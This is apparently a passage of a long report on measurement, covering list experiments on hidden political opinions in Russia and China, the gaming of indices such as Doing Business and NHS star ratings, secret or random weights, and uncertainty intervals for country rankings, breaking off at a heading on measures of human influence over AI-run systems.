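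The deflation may also differ in size between politicians. If it does, researchers can't use Castro's gap to correct Putin's, and the experiments don't show how popular anyone was.

Nobody knows why deflation seems to have grown since 2015. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and the polling company now assigned people to the groups itself, but neither change is an obvious cause. When the team replaced the other politicians' names with a list of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", the gaps were even larger, at 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

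### Other ways for a list to go wrong

The usual statistical test for problems with a list experiment would often miss deflation. It checks for patterns that honest counting could not produce, such as more people with very low counts on the longer list than on the shorter one. If real support is 60% and deflation lowers the estimate to 40%, the counts may show no such pattern. Blair and colleagues report that 160 of 166 list experiments passed this test, but deflation could still have affected some of those that passed.

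Longer lists can also raise the count. Frye and colleagues mention that a similar experiment on Putin, using online samples, found inflation instead of deflation. A study from Singapore, summarised by PoliSciData, found inflation only among people with little education. It recommends adding a statement that is necessarily false to the shorter list, so that both groups see the same number of statements.

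Some people don't read the list at all. If a share $e$ of them pick a number at random, the estimate moves towards 50%:

$$\hat{p} = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

If real support were 86% and a fifth of people answered at random, the list would show 79%. Random answers could not have lowered Castro's support from 56% to 34% in the March 2021 results.

A list also fails to protect people who agree with none of its statements or all of them. Answering zero reveals that a person doesn't support the leader, which is called a floor effect. If a fifth of the group with the longer list would honestly answer zero, but half of them say one to be safe, the leader's estimated support rises by 10 points. Someone who agrees with everything reveals each of their opinions (a ceiling effect), which matters more if the sensitive statement criticises the government. Researchers reduce both problems by choosing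 the harmless statements so that few people agree with all of them or none of them.

Refusal to take part is a separate problem that list experiments can't fix. In the Russian surveys of 2020 to 2022, only 43 to 54% of the people approached cooperated. If 45% cooperated, and 63% of them but only 40% of the others supported Putin, even a perfect list experiment would put his support at 63%, when it would be about 50% in the whole population.

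The Russian sociologist Grigory Yudin raises a more basic objection in *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*. He argues that many Russians have no hidden opinion to reveal, because having no political views is safer and easier. They hear a question about Putin as a test of loyalty and give the expected answer, much as people reply to a religious greeting. He also doubts that someone interrupted at home can keep count of four statements.

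More recent evidence gives Yudin some support. Re: Russia's *Russian Society and the War* describes an online survey of 2,000 Russians in July 2025. Just over a quarter had strong positive feelings about politics, such as pride and trust, and these people strongly supported Putin. A direct approval rating of 80% would therefore have to include many people with much weaker feelings. An index that counts everyone who approves as a supporter overstates the leader's support, even if they all answer honestly.

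### Why the Chinese results differ so much

Direct surveys in China regularly find that about 90% of people support the Communist Party. In June and November 2020, three political scientists tested this finding with two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, with quotas based on the census. The figures from direct questions below come from the June survey.

| Statement | Direct question | List experiment |
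|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

The researchers conclude that preference falsification is nearly three times as common in China as in Russia, but they took the Russian figure from the 2015 experiments. In 2021, the Russian lists showed a 22-point gap for Castro alone, so a similar amount of deflation could explain most of the Chinese gap.

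Another result from the same surveys is harder to explain as deflation. Asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest said they were afraid of the consequences. The list responses implied that nearly 40% of all respondents stayed away from protests out of fear, and deflation would have lowered this estimate. Random answers could raise it while lowering support for Xi, but about 60% of people would have had to answer at random to reduce his support from 94% to 67%, and the researchers had excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents. Their evidence that many Chinese people hide their opinions is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

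Earlier experiments in China gave very different results. Robinson and Tannenberg's 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four common measures of support. The published version (2019) gave a higher figure, which *Making the List* cites as 25 points. Their online sample was younger, richer and more urban than the population. *Making the List* found that Chinese people consistently overstate their trust in government, but by only 5 to 14 points.

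One list experiment, conducted in person as part of the World Values Survey in China, found no falsification. Its harmless statements included "I attend a sports match once a week", which the authorities could check. A statement such as "I consider myself a sports fan" would have been safer. Interviewers have also reported that people sometimes count the statements on their fingers, which reveals their answers.

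### Support for the war in Ukraine

A few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two researchers asked 3,000 Russians on an online work platform about the "actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". The list version of the question also included three harmless items: monthly payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. On 4 April, support for the military actions was 68% when people were asked directly and 53% when they were asked through the list. *Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) used a later sample and reported 71% support by direct question and 61% by list.

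The gap of 10 to 15 points is similar to Castro's in June 2022, so it could have the same cause. However, in an article on the April sample, Chapkovski and Schaub report that support among people who avoid risks was 66% by direct question and 46% by list experiment, while the two methods gave similar results among people who like risks. It is hard to see why an undercount would affect only cautious people. Still, comparisons between groups are very noisy. Blair and colleagues calculate that two groups in a sample of 3,000 would have to differ by about 18 points for a list experiment to detect the difference reliably.

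Fear may not have been the only reason people overstated their support. In the later sample, 87% of those who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but their support as estimated by the list experiment was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think that some of these viewers were repeating what they thought was the accepted opinion. They also concede that careful people may hide their views even in a list experiment, so real support could be lower than 61%.

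### Coins, birthdays and endorsements

Researchers have other ways to hide individual answers. In randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person's answer depends partly on chance. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025), a computer science paper, describes a version that works with coins. Suppose each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "no" expresses an opinion, but the researcher can calculate the true share from the share $y$ who say "yes":

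$$\hat{p} = 2y - 0.5$$

If 60% of respondents say "yes" in this coin-toss survey, estimated real support is 70%. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 2.2 points, about half that of a list experiment. But a frightened person whose coin requires a "no" may say "yes" anyway, which would make the estimate too high.

The crosswise model reduces this temptation by pairing the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in the first three months of the year. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different, so neither reply is obviously safer. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) reports simulations in which the method's confidence intervals stayed reliable even when some people lied. But the simulations assumed that lying out of shame and lying to boast were equally common,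 and in a dictatorship almost everyone who lies about the leader would lie in the same direction.

An endorsement experiment avoids asking people their opinion of the leader. Everyone rates the same policy, but a random half are first told that the leader supports it. If their ratings are higher, people probably think well of him. The result is a difference in ratings, not a percentage of supporters, so it would be hard to compare between countries in an index. Those told of the leader's support may also rate the policy higher because they now know which answer is safe.

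### A yearly score or an occasional audit?

An index compares countries and years, and preference falsification can distort both comparisons. If 80% of people in a dictatorship and 60% in a democracy say they trust their government, the difference may be real, or people in the dictatorship may just be more afraid to say they don't. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that international comparisons may be biased for this reason.

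List experiments are too noisy to replace direct questions in a yearly index. With 2,000 respondents a year, an estimate has to change by about 11 points before the change is statistically significant, compared with 3 points for a direct question. Correcting each year's estimate with a placebo raises the threshold to about 16 points. The lists would detect only changes about as large as the one around the invasion of Ukraine, when Putin's support rose by 15 points in a year on the direct question and by about as much on the lists.

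In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, and each group gets the sensitive statement on a different one. This roughly halves the variance and lowers the threshold to about 8 points. But the order of the lists may affect the answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research*, a 2026 study of people who use AI to complete online surveys, found an order effect of 6.7 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 17.2. An effect at the top of that range would exceed the bias most list experiments try to measure.

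The experiments with Castro show that researchers can't safely assume deflation is the same every year. His gap was 9 points in 2015, 22 in 2021 and 14 in 2022, though some of that variation is chance. If deflation were constant, it would cancel out when researchers compare two years, just as a lasting difference in method does in the comparison of official and survey figures.

Producers of yearly indices have cheaper options. Interviewers can let people put a written answer in a sealed box, or play them the questions through headphones. Blair and colleagues note that this protects people from the interviewer and from relatives in the room without adding noise to the data. It protects them less from the state, which may later be able to match answers to names.

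A producer can also look for signs of fear in ordinary survey data. *In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, people skip the political questions no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests that falsification is less common than critics assume. Skipping was more common under regimes without competitive elections for the top office. But this measure can't detect people who answer every question and lie.

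*Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) uses a statistical model to group survey respondents by their pattern of answers. The groups are true supporters, open critics and people who appear to be hiding their views. Someone who praises the government but complains about everything it does might belong to the last group, or might just have mixed feelings.

List experiments are better suited to an occasional audit of direct answers. Every few years, a producer could run a large double list experiment with several placebos in the countries where it most suspects fear. An experiment with 2,000 or more people would have a fair chance of detecting a 14-point bias, the average that Blair and colleagues found, but not a 5-point bias. The producer should publish the result next to the country's score instead of using it to correct the score, because a correction might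 penalise the country for deflation.

Such an audit could expose false support, but it probably wouldn't deter a government from frightening its citizens. Governments arrest critics mainly to stay in power, and a better survey result is a side effect. A government that disliked the audit could also ban the survey, and might face fewer objections than if it banned a count of vaccinated children.

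## Does publishing the method make an index easier to game?

Publishing the method usually makes an index easier for governments to game, but hiding it makes it easier for the producer to cheat. Doing Business published its method, so outside researchers could recalculate Chile's ranks and show how far changes of method had moved them. But every government could also see which easy reforms would earn points. This increased the index's targetability, which is how easily a rated party can work out which action will raise its score.

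The U.S. News ranking is an unusually easy target for American law schools. In 2013 the magazine gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) report in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that some schools responded by cutting their number of full-time students to raise the median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates. The magazine had already said in 2010 that it would become less open about key details.

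### When hidden weights help

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues turned this idea into a model. An agent works on two tasks, one of which is easier, and only the agent knows which. If task 1 is the easier one, the cost of efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

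$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times harder task 2 is. The principal, who sets the rewards, wants progress on both tasks and gains

$$\frac{\delta\, e_{\text{low}} + e_{\text{high}}}{\delta + 1}$$

from the smaller and larger effort. The higher $\delta$ is, the more the neglected task matters.

If the agent knows how much each task pays, it works only on the easier one unless the rewards exactly offset the difference in difficulty. Rewards that do this for one kind of agent are too generous to the other kind. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of open linear reward schemes gets both kinds to work on both tasks, even if agents can choose between the schemes.

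The principal can instead commit to a coin toss between two formulas. One pays $\beta$ per point on task 1 and $k\beta$ on task 2, with $k$ below 1, and the other reverses the two rates. An agent who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both tasks. As long as it does some of each, the gap between its efforts is

$$e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

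where $r$ is its dislike of risk. Doubling $r$ halves the gap. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0 shrinks the gap by about 85%, so a little uncertainty about the weights achieves much less than a lot.

### A government with ten units of effort

Suppose a government has ten units of effort to improve its courts. Each unit spent on online forms adds 2 points to one indicator, and each unit spent on training judges adds 1 point to another. If the producer publishes equal weights, a government that spends $x$ units on forms scores

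$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10-x) = 5 + \tfrac{x}{2}$$

It will therefore spend all ten units on forms. The producer could publish weights of one third for forms and two thirds for judges, which would make a unit of effort worth the same on either. But these weights would make the imbalance worse in a country where training is the easier reform, so an index that uses the same weights everywhere can't correct for both countries.

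Now suppose a coin toss, after the work is done, decides which of the two indicators counts. The expected score is still $5 + x/2$, so a government that cares only about the average does what it did before, but one that dislikes risk spreads its effort between the two.

| Weights | Value the government puts on a score $S$ | Units on forms | Units on judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, equal | Any that rises with $S$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
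| Coin toss | $S$ (no dislike of risk) | 10 | 0 | 20 or 0 |
| Coin toss | $\sqrt{S}$ (some dislike) | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 or 3.3 |
| Coin toss | $\ln S$ (strong dislike) | 5 | 5 | 10 or 5 |

The country gains from the even split if online forms are useless without competent judges. But if each reform is useful by itself, the coin toss has cut the total improvement from 20 points to 15.

Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights works better than the best open scheme only if the agent knows its own costs better than the principal does, the agent dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks, and the principal highly values balance between the tasks ($\delta > \lambda$). The advantage grows when the tasks differ little in cost and when errors in measuring them are small or positively correlated.

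Governments surely know more than index producers about which reforms are easy, but it is less clear that they dislike risk. A minister who is behind in the polls may welcome a gamble, and a government that expects a new coin toss every year can rely on good and bad years averaging out. In the example, the score of a government that trains no judges has a standard deviation of 10 points in a single year, but the standard deviation of its ten-year average is only 3.2 points.

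An open formula can also reward balance. If the producer multiplies the two indicators, the score is $2x(10-x)$, which is highest at $x = 5$. The government then splits its effort evenly, even though it knows the formula and doesn't mind risk. Ederer and colleagues concede that a sufficiently complex open scheme could outperform their coin toss, but they set such schemes aside because they are hard to describe and understand. Multiplying a few components is fairly simple, and V-Dem already does it in half of its Electoral Democracy Index. An index producer that wants balanced reforms therefore has little need for secret weights.

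### Published targets in English hospitals

The English health service tested published targets on a large scale. From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, a local body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other care, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The fifth and final ratings came out in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The ratings depended on about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs.

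Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that the recorded share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was recorded as having waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

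Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to below the eight-minute limit. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but 77% of patients in an independent survey recalled leaving within that time.

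Bevan and Hood conclude that targets should be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". They compare this to a lottery, whose rules can be public although nobody knows the winning numbers in advance. If the government had measured emergency waits in a randomly chosen week, hospitals could not have brought in extra staff just for that week. If follow-up appointments might also have been measured, cancelling them would have been riskier. But random measurement would not have stopped ambulance trusts from rewriting their own records. Preventing that required auditing the data, which nobody did systematically.

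The English evidence covers only published targets, so it doesn't show what would have happened under unpredictable ones. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't provide that comparison either, because they had no star ratings. Publicity may also have caused much of the real improvement. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that the regime worked by focusing managers on waiting times. That fits the theory, in which publishing the weights works better when the principal cares much more about progress on one task than about balance.

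### What producers keep open

A producer can publish some parts of an index and withhold others. The description of V-Dem's practice below is based on Coppedge and colleagues, and that of B-READY's is based on the World Bank's *General Methodology* and its earlier documents.

| Part | Doing Business | B-READY | V-Dem | PISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Items | Public | Public, with annotated questionnaires | Public | Some public, many secret |
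| Weights | Public | Public | Index formula public, each coder's weight estimated later | Method public, difficulty of items estimated from the answers |
| Who answers | Local lawyers, consultants and officials | Private specialists and sampled firms | Country experts, names secret | Pupils drawn at random |
| Raw data | Public by country and indicator | Detailed data promised | Each coder's ratings, without names | Pupils' answers, without names |
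| Code or other means of checking | Outsiders could recalculate ranks | Tools promised | Model equations and the full distribution of its estimates | Statistical method public |
| Time of release | Yearly | 2026 handbook out before the 2026 results | Every March | The year after the test |

V-Dem and PISA come closest to what Bevan and Hood recommend. V-Dem publishes how it weights its coders, but a government can't know in advance which of them will get the highest reliability estimates. PISA's design is public too, but nobody can predict which pupil will get which questions.

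B-READY is easier to target because its annotated questionnaires and handbooks show which legal provisions earn points. This matters most for the rule indicators, where a government can pass a law without enforcing it. Publishing the firm survey questions is less risky, since a minister who knows them still has to change what many firms report.

### The costs of secrecy

Governments can more easily dismiss a bad score if they can't check it. This is a good argument against keeping the method secret permanently, but a weaker one against withholding some details until the scores are published. Students accept exams with unseen questions because they know the syllabus and can see their marks afterwards. Ederer and colleagues also mention that courts often prefer vague standards to precise rules, partly because precise rules are easier to game.

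Secrecy could also leave honest reformers without guidance. A justice minister who wants better courts needs to know what the index counts as a good court, so hiding the concept or all the items would defeat one purpose of publishing an index. Hiding only the weights would do less harm, because the minister would still know what to improve, though not which improvement would earn the most points.

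Fixed secret weights would probably not stay secret for long. If a producer publishes ten topic scores and an overall score that is their weighted average, each country's results give one equation for the weights. The weights add up to one, so results from nine countries are normally enough to calculate all ten. If the producer rounds the scores, the calculation needs only a few more countries. Even before anyone calculated the weights, a leak would help the governments with the best contacts, which is arguably less fair than telling everyone. If the producer instead draws the weights by lot after collecting the data, they can't leak beforehand.

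The most serious danger is a dishonest producer. Suppose country A scores 14 on laws and 4 on practice, while B scores 8 and 9. A producer that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can put either country first without falsifying anything. An earlier version of Ederer and colleagues' paper found that letting the principal choose the formula afterwards works at least as well as choosing it by coin toss, because the more an agent concentrates on the easier task, the less likely that task is to earn the higher rate. But the principal in the model has no favourites, whereas the World Bank did in 2017, when the president's aides asked what adding Hong Kong would do for China's rank. A producer that wants unpredictable weights should therefore choose them by public lottery.

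### Surprise without lasting secrecy

As a compromise, an index producer can publish a large pool of indicators and use a random subset each year. Suppose an easy trick raises one indicator by 100 points. In an index that averages 12 fixed indicators, the trick adds 8.3 points to the score. If the producer instead draws the 12 from a public pool of 60, the trick has a one in five chance of counting and adds 1.7 points on average. Measuring all 60 every year would reduce the average gain just as much but cost far more.

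The draw also adds noise. If a country's scores on the 60 indicators have a standard deviation of 20 points, the draw typically moves its average by about 5 points, and the change between two years by about 7. Few real reforms have effects large enough to distinguish from that noise. The producer could keep some indicators every year to measure trends, as PISA does with its questions, but governments would soon learn which ones to target.

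Index producers would often do better to keep the indicators fixed and randomise where and when they measure them. B-READY's business entry score, for example, covers one type of company in one city, so a government could raise it by opening a fast counter for only those companies. If the World Bank drew several cities and company types by lot at the end of the year, the government would have to speed up registration almost everywhere. The indicator would still measure the same thing each year, though the Bank would have to find experts in more cities.

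Delayed release works for information that is dangerous only while it is new. For example, V-Dem publishes individual coders' ratings every March, and a government could use them to check whether the coders it had pressured complied. Holding back the latest ratings for a few years would make this harder, but it would also stop outside researchers from checking the newest scores, which newspapers and governments care about most.

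An outside auditor could check them in the meantime. With full access, the auditor could also find out whether V-Dem's coders have the political ties its screening is meant to exclude, without publishing their names. The auditor must have no stake in the scores. Bevan and Hood point out that in the Soviet Union the bodies that supervised factories had a stake in the same production figures as the factories, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

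Auditors should also visit in person. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. Some World Bank employees kept quiet about the changes to China's data. With an outside auditor, they could have told someone who did not answer to their managers.

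## Do uncertainty intervals weaken the race for ranks?

An index producer can publish uncertainty intervals, the ranges within which true scores or ranks plausibly lie, without showing governments where the easiest points are. If everyone took these intervals seriously, a rise of a few places would be worth little to a government. Intervals protect careful readers from false conclusions, but it is much less clear that they discourage governments from chasing ranks. After the World Bank stopped publishing an overall rank, at least one government agency announced one anyway.

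### Two points apart

Suppose country A scores 72 and country B scores 70, each with a standard error of 2. A ranking puts A above B, as it would if the gap were 0.2 points or 20. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the reader knows nothing else about the two countries, the probability that A is truly better is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{72-70}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$$

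The ranking has about a one in four chance of putting the two countries in the wrong order. The gap between them would have to reach about 5.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The number of places between two countries in a ranking depends on how many others have scores between theirs. If country A scores 72, country B scores 70, and 20 countries score in between, B ranks 21 places below A. This is how a change of less than one point could move China seven places in Doing Business.

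Readers can also easily misread intervals by checking whether they overlap. Suppose two countries score 72 and 66, with 95% intervals of about 68 to 76 and 62 to 70. The intervals overlap, yet the 6-point gap is statistically significant. To compare two countries, a reader needs the uncertainty of the difference between their scores.

### From an interval for a score to an interval for a rank

A country's rank depends on every other country's score as well as its own, so an interval for its score does not directly give one for its rank. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, compare each country with all the others and count the clear differences. If $N_b$ of $p$ countries are clearly better and $N_w$ are clearly worse, the country's rank lies in the range

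$$N_b + 1 \ \text{ to } \ p - N_w$$

If a country in a group of five is clearly worse than one of the others and clearly better than another, its rank is between 2 and 4. The table shows some results from a ranking of 36 OECD countries by their reading scores in PISA 2018.

| Country | Score | Standard error | Place | 95% interval for the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 523.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 1–5 |
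| Ireland | 518.1 | 2.2 | 4 | 1–7 |
| Korea | 514.1 | 2.9 | 5 | 1–11 |
| Chile | 452.3 | 2.6 | 34 | 32–34 |
| Colombia | 412.3 | 3.3 | 36 | 35–36 |

Estonia scored 9 points more than Korea, which would be a significant difference if only those two countries were compared. But Korea's interval still includes first place, because the method compares Korea with 35 countries and so requires stronger evidence for each comparison. Without this correction, some of the 35 differences would probably look significant by chance.

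Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing its country's true rank, so they suit a minister who wants to know about one country. A newspaper that prints the whole table needs intervals that have a 95% chance of all being correct at once, and those are at least as wide. Mogstad and colleagues found that the PISA ranking remained fairly informative even with this second kind of interval, especially at the top and bottom, but eight countries could plausibly have been among the top three in reading.

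The OECD had published its own "range of ranks" for 2018, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. Mogstad and colleagues show that intervals calculated this way can miss the true rank too often, particularly when countries have similar scores. Their own method needs only the scores and standard errors. *csranks* (2024) describes a software package that calculates such intervals.

### When the indicators disagree

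PISA can measure reading quite precisely because it tests thousands of pupils in each country. Most indices combine indicators of different things, which creates another kind of uncertainty. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, treat each indicator as a noisy signal of a country's true performance:

$$x_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

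Here $x_{ij}$ is country $i$'s value on indicator $j$, $f_i$ is its true performance, $\alpha_j$ is the indicator's average level, $\beta_j$ is how strongly the indicator responds to performance, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. If all the indicators ranked the countries in the same order, the overall ranking would be exact. The more their rankings differ, the wider the intervals.

Høyland and colleagues applied this model to three indices. In the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, 31 countries had at least a 5% chance of belonging in the top ten, as did 20 in Doing Business and 17 in Freedom in the World. Their ranking for the Human Development Index was almost identical to the published one, with a correlation of 0.995, so they disputed only its apparent precision.

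More than 100 countries in the middle of the Doing Business ranking were almost impossible to tell apart. The World Bank had praised Georgia, Saudi Arabia and Mauritius for reaching 18th, 23rd and 27th place, but their 95% intervals ran from 14th to 60th, 18th to 74th and 21st to 86th. Macedonia had advertised its rise on a full page of an *Economist* publication, but its true place could have been anywhere from 67th to 119th. Høyland and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in the version they published in 2012.

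A critic could object that a country with quick registration and slow courts has a mixed record, not an uncertain one. If "ease of doing business" simply means the average of the indicators, their disagreement creates no uncertainty about that average. Høyland and colleagues reply with the example of human development, which income, schooling and life expectancy reflect but can't completely define. This is convincing for any index meant to measure more than its own indicators, but the width of the intervals then depends on a model that a government could dispute.

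Neither kind of interval accounts for gaming. Catalonia's PISA scores could have had ordinary standard errors even though schools left out almost a quarter of the chosen pupils, because a standard error measures chance variation from sampling, not the effect of excluding pupils. A government that passed every law on the Doing Business list would have made its indicators agree more closely, even if firms noticed no difference.

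### What producers publish now

The Worldwide Governance Indicators include a margin of error for each score, and Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) discuss how to use these margins when comparing countries and years. The World Bank revised the indicators in 2025. According to the World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026), a 0–100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries has replaced the percentile ranks.

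A percentile rank is the share of countries that score lower. If 20 of 200 countries overtook a country that had not changed, its percentile rank would fall by 10 points, but its score on the new scale would stay the same. The World Bank has also changed the model so the world average can rise or fall over time. A government can now see whether its own score has changed, not just whether it has overtaken others, but anyone can still sort the scores into a ranking.

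The margins of error also depend on how many sources cover a country. The World Bank warns that removing sources would make the estimates less precise. If $n$ sources are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a country with four sources has twice the standard error of one with 16. A government that kept surveyors out could therefore make it harder to show that it performs worse than its neighbours.

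The Corruption Perceptions Index, published by the campaign group Transparency International, also has a standard error and an interval for each score. Its *Short Methodology Note* explains that these reflect how much a country's sources differ, and that a country needs at least three sources to be included. If all the sources share a bias, they will agree and the interval will be narrow. V-Dem's intervals, which come from its measurement model, have the same weakness when a government has captured a whole panel.

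OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* lists, for each country, the others whose average score is not statistically different. The United States came 13th in science with 502 points, but the scores of 13 other countries, from the United Kingdom in 8th to Belgium in 21st, were not statistically different from its own. By the counting rule above, its rank was somewhere between 8 and 21. If the OECD tested each pair separately, the true range is probably somewhat wider. The range also doesn't account for possible bias from the American schools that refused to take part.

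The OECD's lists show why it is hard to replace ranks with non-overlapping groups. Finland's science score was not clearly different from Australia's or Ireland's, but Australia's was clearly higher than Ireland's. Any grouping must therefore either put Australia and Ireland together despite their clear difference, or separate Finland from a country whose score was not clearly different from its own.

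### Do governments respond to ranks?

The World Bank expected a simple rank to put pressure on governments. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, quote a 2005 paper by World Bank staff: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." In press reports from 2016, they found statements about the Bank's Doing Business index by senior officials in 26 countries. In half of these countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted to rise from 109th to 40th.

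It is harder to show that ranking changed policy, because the Bank introduced it gradually. It published data online in 2002, lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and a full ranking in 2006. Doshi and colleagues tested whether four measures of how hard it is to start a business improved faster from 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found about 2% fewer procedures and about 5% lower costs than expected, but no clear effect on waiting times or minimum capital. Both effects were significant only at the 10% level, so this is weak evidence that the full ranking had an effect of its own.

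The evidence that governments chose reforms with the ranking in mind is stronger. By 2015, about 50 countries had committees that used Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13. Each reform was associated with a rise of about 1.0 places in countries with a committee and 0.55 in those without. The committees may have picked reforms that earned more places, but governments already keen to rise may have been more likely to set up a committee.

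Doshi and colleagues also tested whether investors pay attention to ranks. They described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 investment professionals in the United States, giving everyone the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. They told one group that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, told another that it ranked 130th, and gave a third no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing there, the group told 30th scored 1.1 points higher than the group told 130th. Compared with no rank, a rank of 130th reduced willingness by about one point, while a rank of 30th made no significant difference.

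This shows that a bad rank could reduce investment in a country, but not that investors care about small changes. A gap of 100 places is so large that even an investor who knew about the intervals would have had reason to react. In a closer test of uncertainty intervals, researchers would tell each investor that a country ranked either 78th or 85th, and would also show a random half of them the interval. If only the investors who didn't see the interval preferred the country when it ranked 78th, publishing intervals would reduce the reward for the kind of change that World Bank staff made for China.

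The history of Doing Business gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty intervals weaken the race for ranks. The University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* credits Høyland and colleagues with getting the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty. If so, the change did not stop Chinese officials and the Bank president's aides from caring about seven places in the rankings in 2017.

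### Ranks that the World Bank did not publish

B-READY offers a natural test of a bigger change, which is to have no official overall rank. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes Ernesto Perez, head of the Philippines' Anti-Red Tape Authority, as saying the country had "placed 53rd out of 101 economies". Anyone can produce such a rank by averaging each country's three pillar scores and sorting the results.

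Perez also announced that the Philippines ranked 26th for its regulatory framework and 51st for public services. Those ranks fall in the second and third of B-READY's five groups, and reporting the groups instead would have been less precise but safer. The Manila Times gives no rank for operational efficiency, the pillar that measures what happens in practice. The country probably did worse on that pillar, since its overall rank was lower than the other two. Perez acknowledged lower scores for insolvency, international trade and labour.

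Azerbaijan did best on a single topic, financial services. azranking.az's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* presents the country's score of 87.2 as first place among the 101 economies. Azerbaijan earned 94.1 points for its rules on this topic but only 77.5 for operational efficiency.

Removing the overall rank gives governments more results to choose from when they want good publicity. If a country's ranks on the ten topics were independent, it would have a 65% chance of reaching the top tenth on at least one ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). The real chance is lower for most countries, because those that do badly on one topic tend to do badly on others.

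These announcements don't prove that B-READY's format failed. Officials can boast about a rank without gaming the index, and they might have competed even harder if the Bank had published a single ranking. Researchers could test this by comparing how often governments set target ranks under the two indices, and by checking whether their reforms cluster just below the boundaries between B-READY's groups.

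### When would an interval change a government's decision?

In the earlier example, a better score was worth 100 to the government, and gaming stopped being worthwhile when that value fell to 25. Suppose the change in score falls within the uncertainty interval, and careful readers such as researchers and credit analysts ignore the change. Gaming would stop being worthwhile only if those readers accounted for at least three quarters of the better score's value. If most of the value comes from headlines and voters, publishing an interval does little to discourage gaming.

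Even expert readers may ignore published uncertainty. Mogstad and colleagues describe an experiment in and around Seattle that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods where children from such families had gone on to earn more. The data came with standard errors, but the researchers chose the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimates. Mogstad and colleagues found that these neighbourhoods were not clearly better than the rest.

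Intervals can have more effect if a funder uses them in its decisions. Doshi and colleagues note that an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, has used Doing Business indicators in awarding money. If a funder pays $100 million to every country that scores at least 70, a rise from 69.9 to 70.1 is worth $100 million. The funder could instead multiply the grant by the probability that the country's true score is above 70. With a standard error of 2, the same rise would increase that probability from 48% to 52% and the grant by only $4 million. A government could still profit from a ten-point rise, whether or not the improvement was real.

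## What measures of human influence over AI-run systems exist, and who could game them?

The main published measures of human influence over AI-run systems cover one company, a group of companies or individual conversations. None of the measures below compares countries, and most measure something narrower than influence, such as how much work AI does.

### Who can see, change and reverse a decision?

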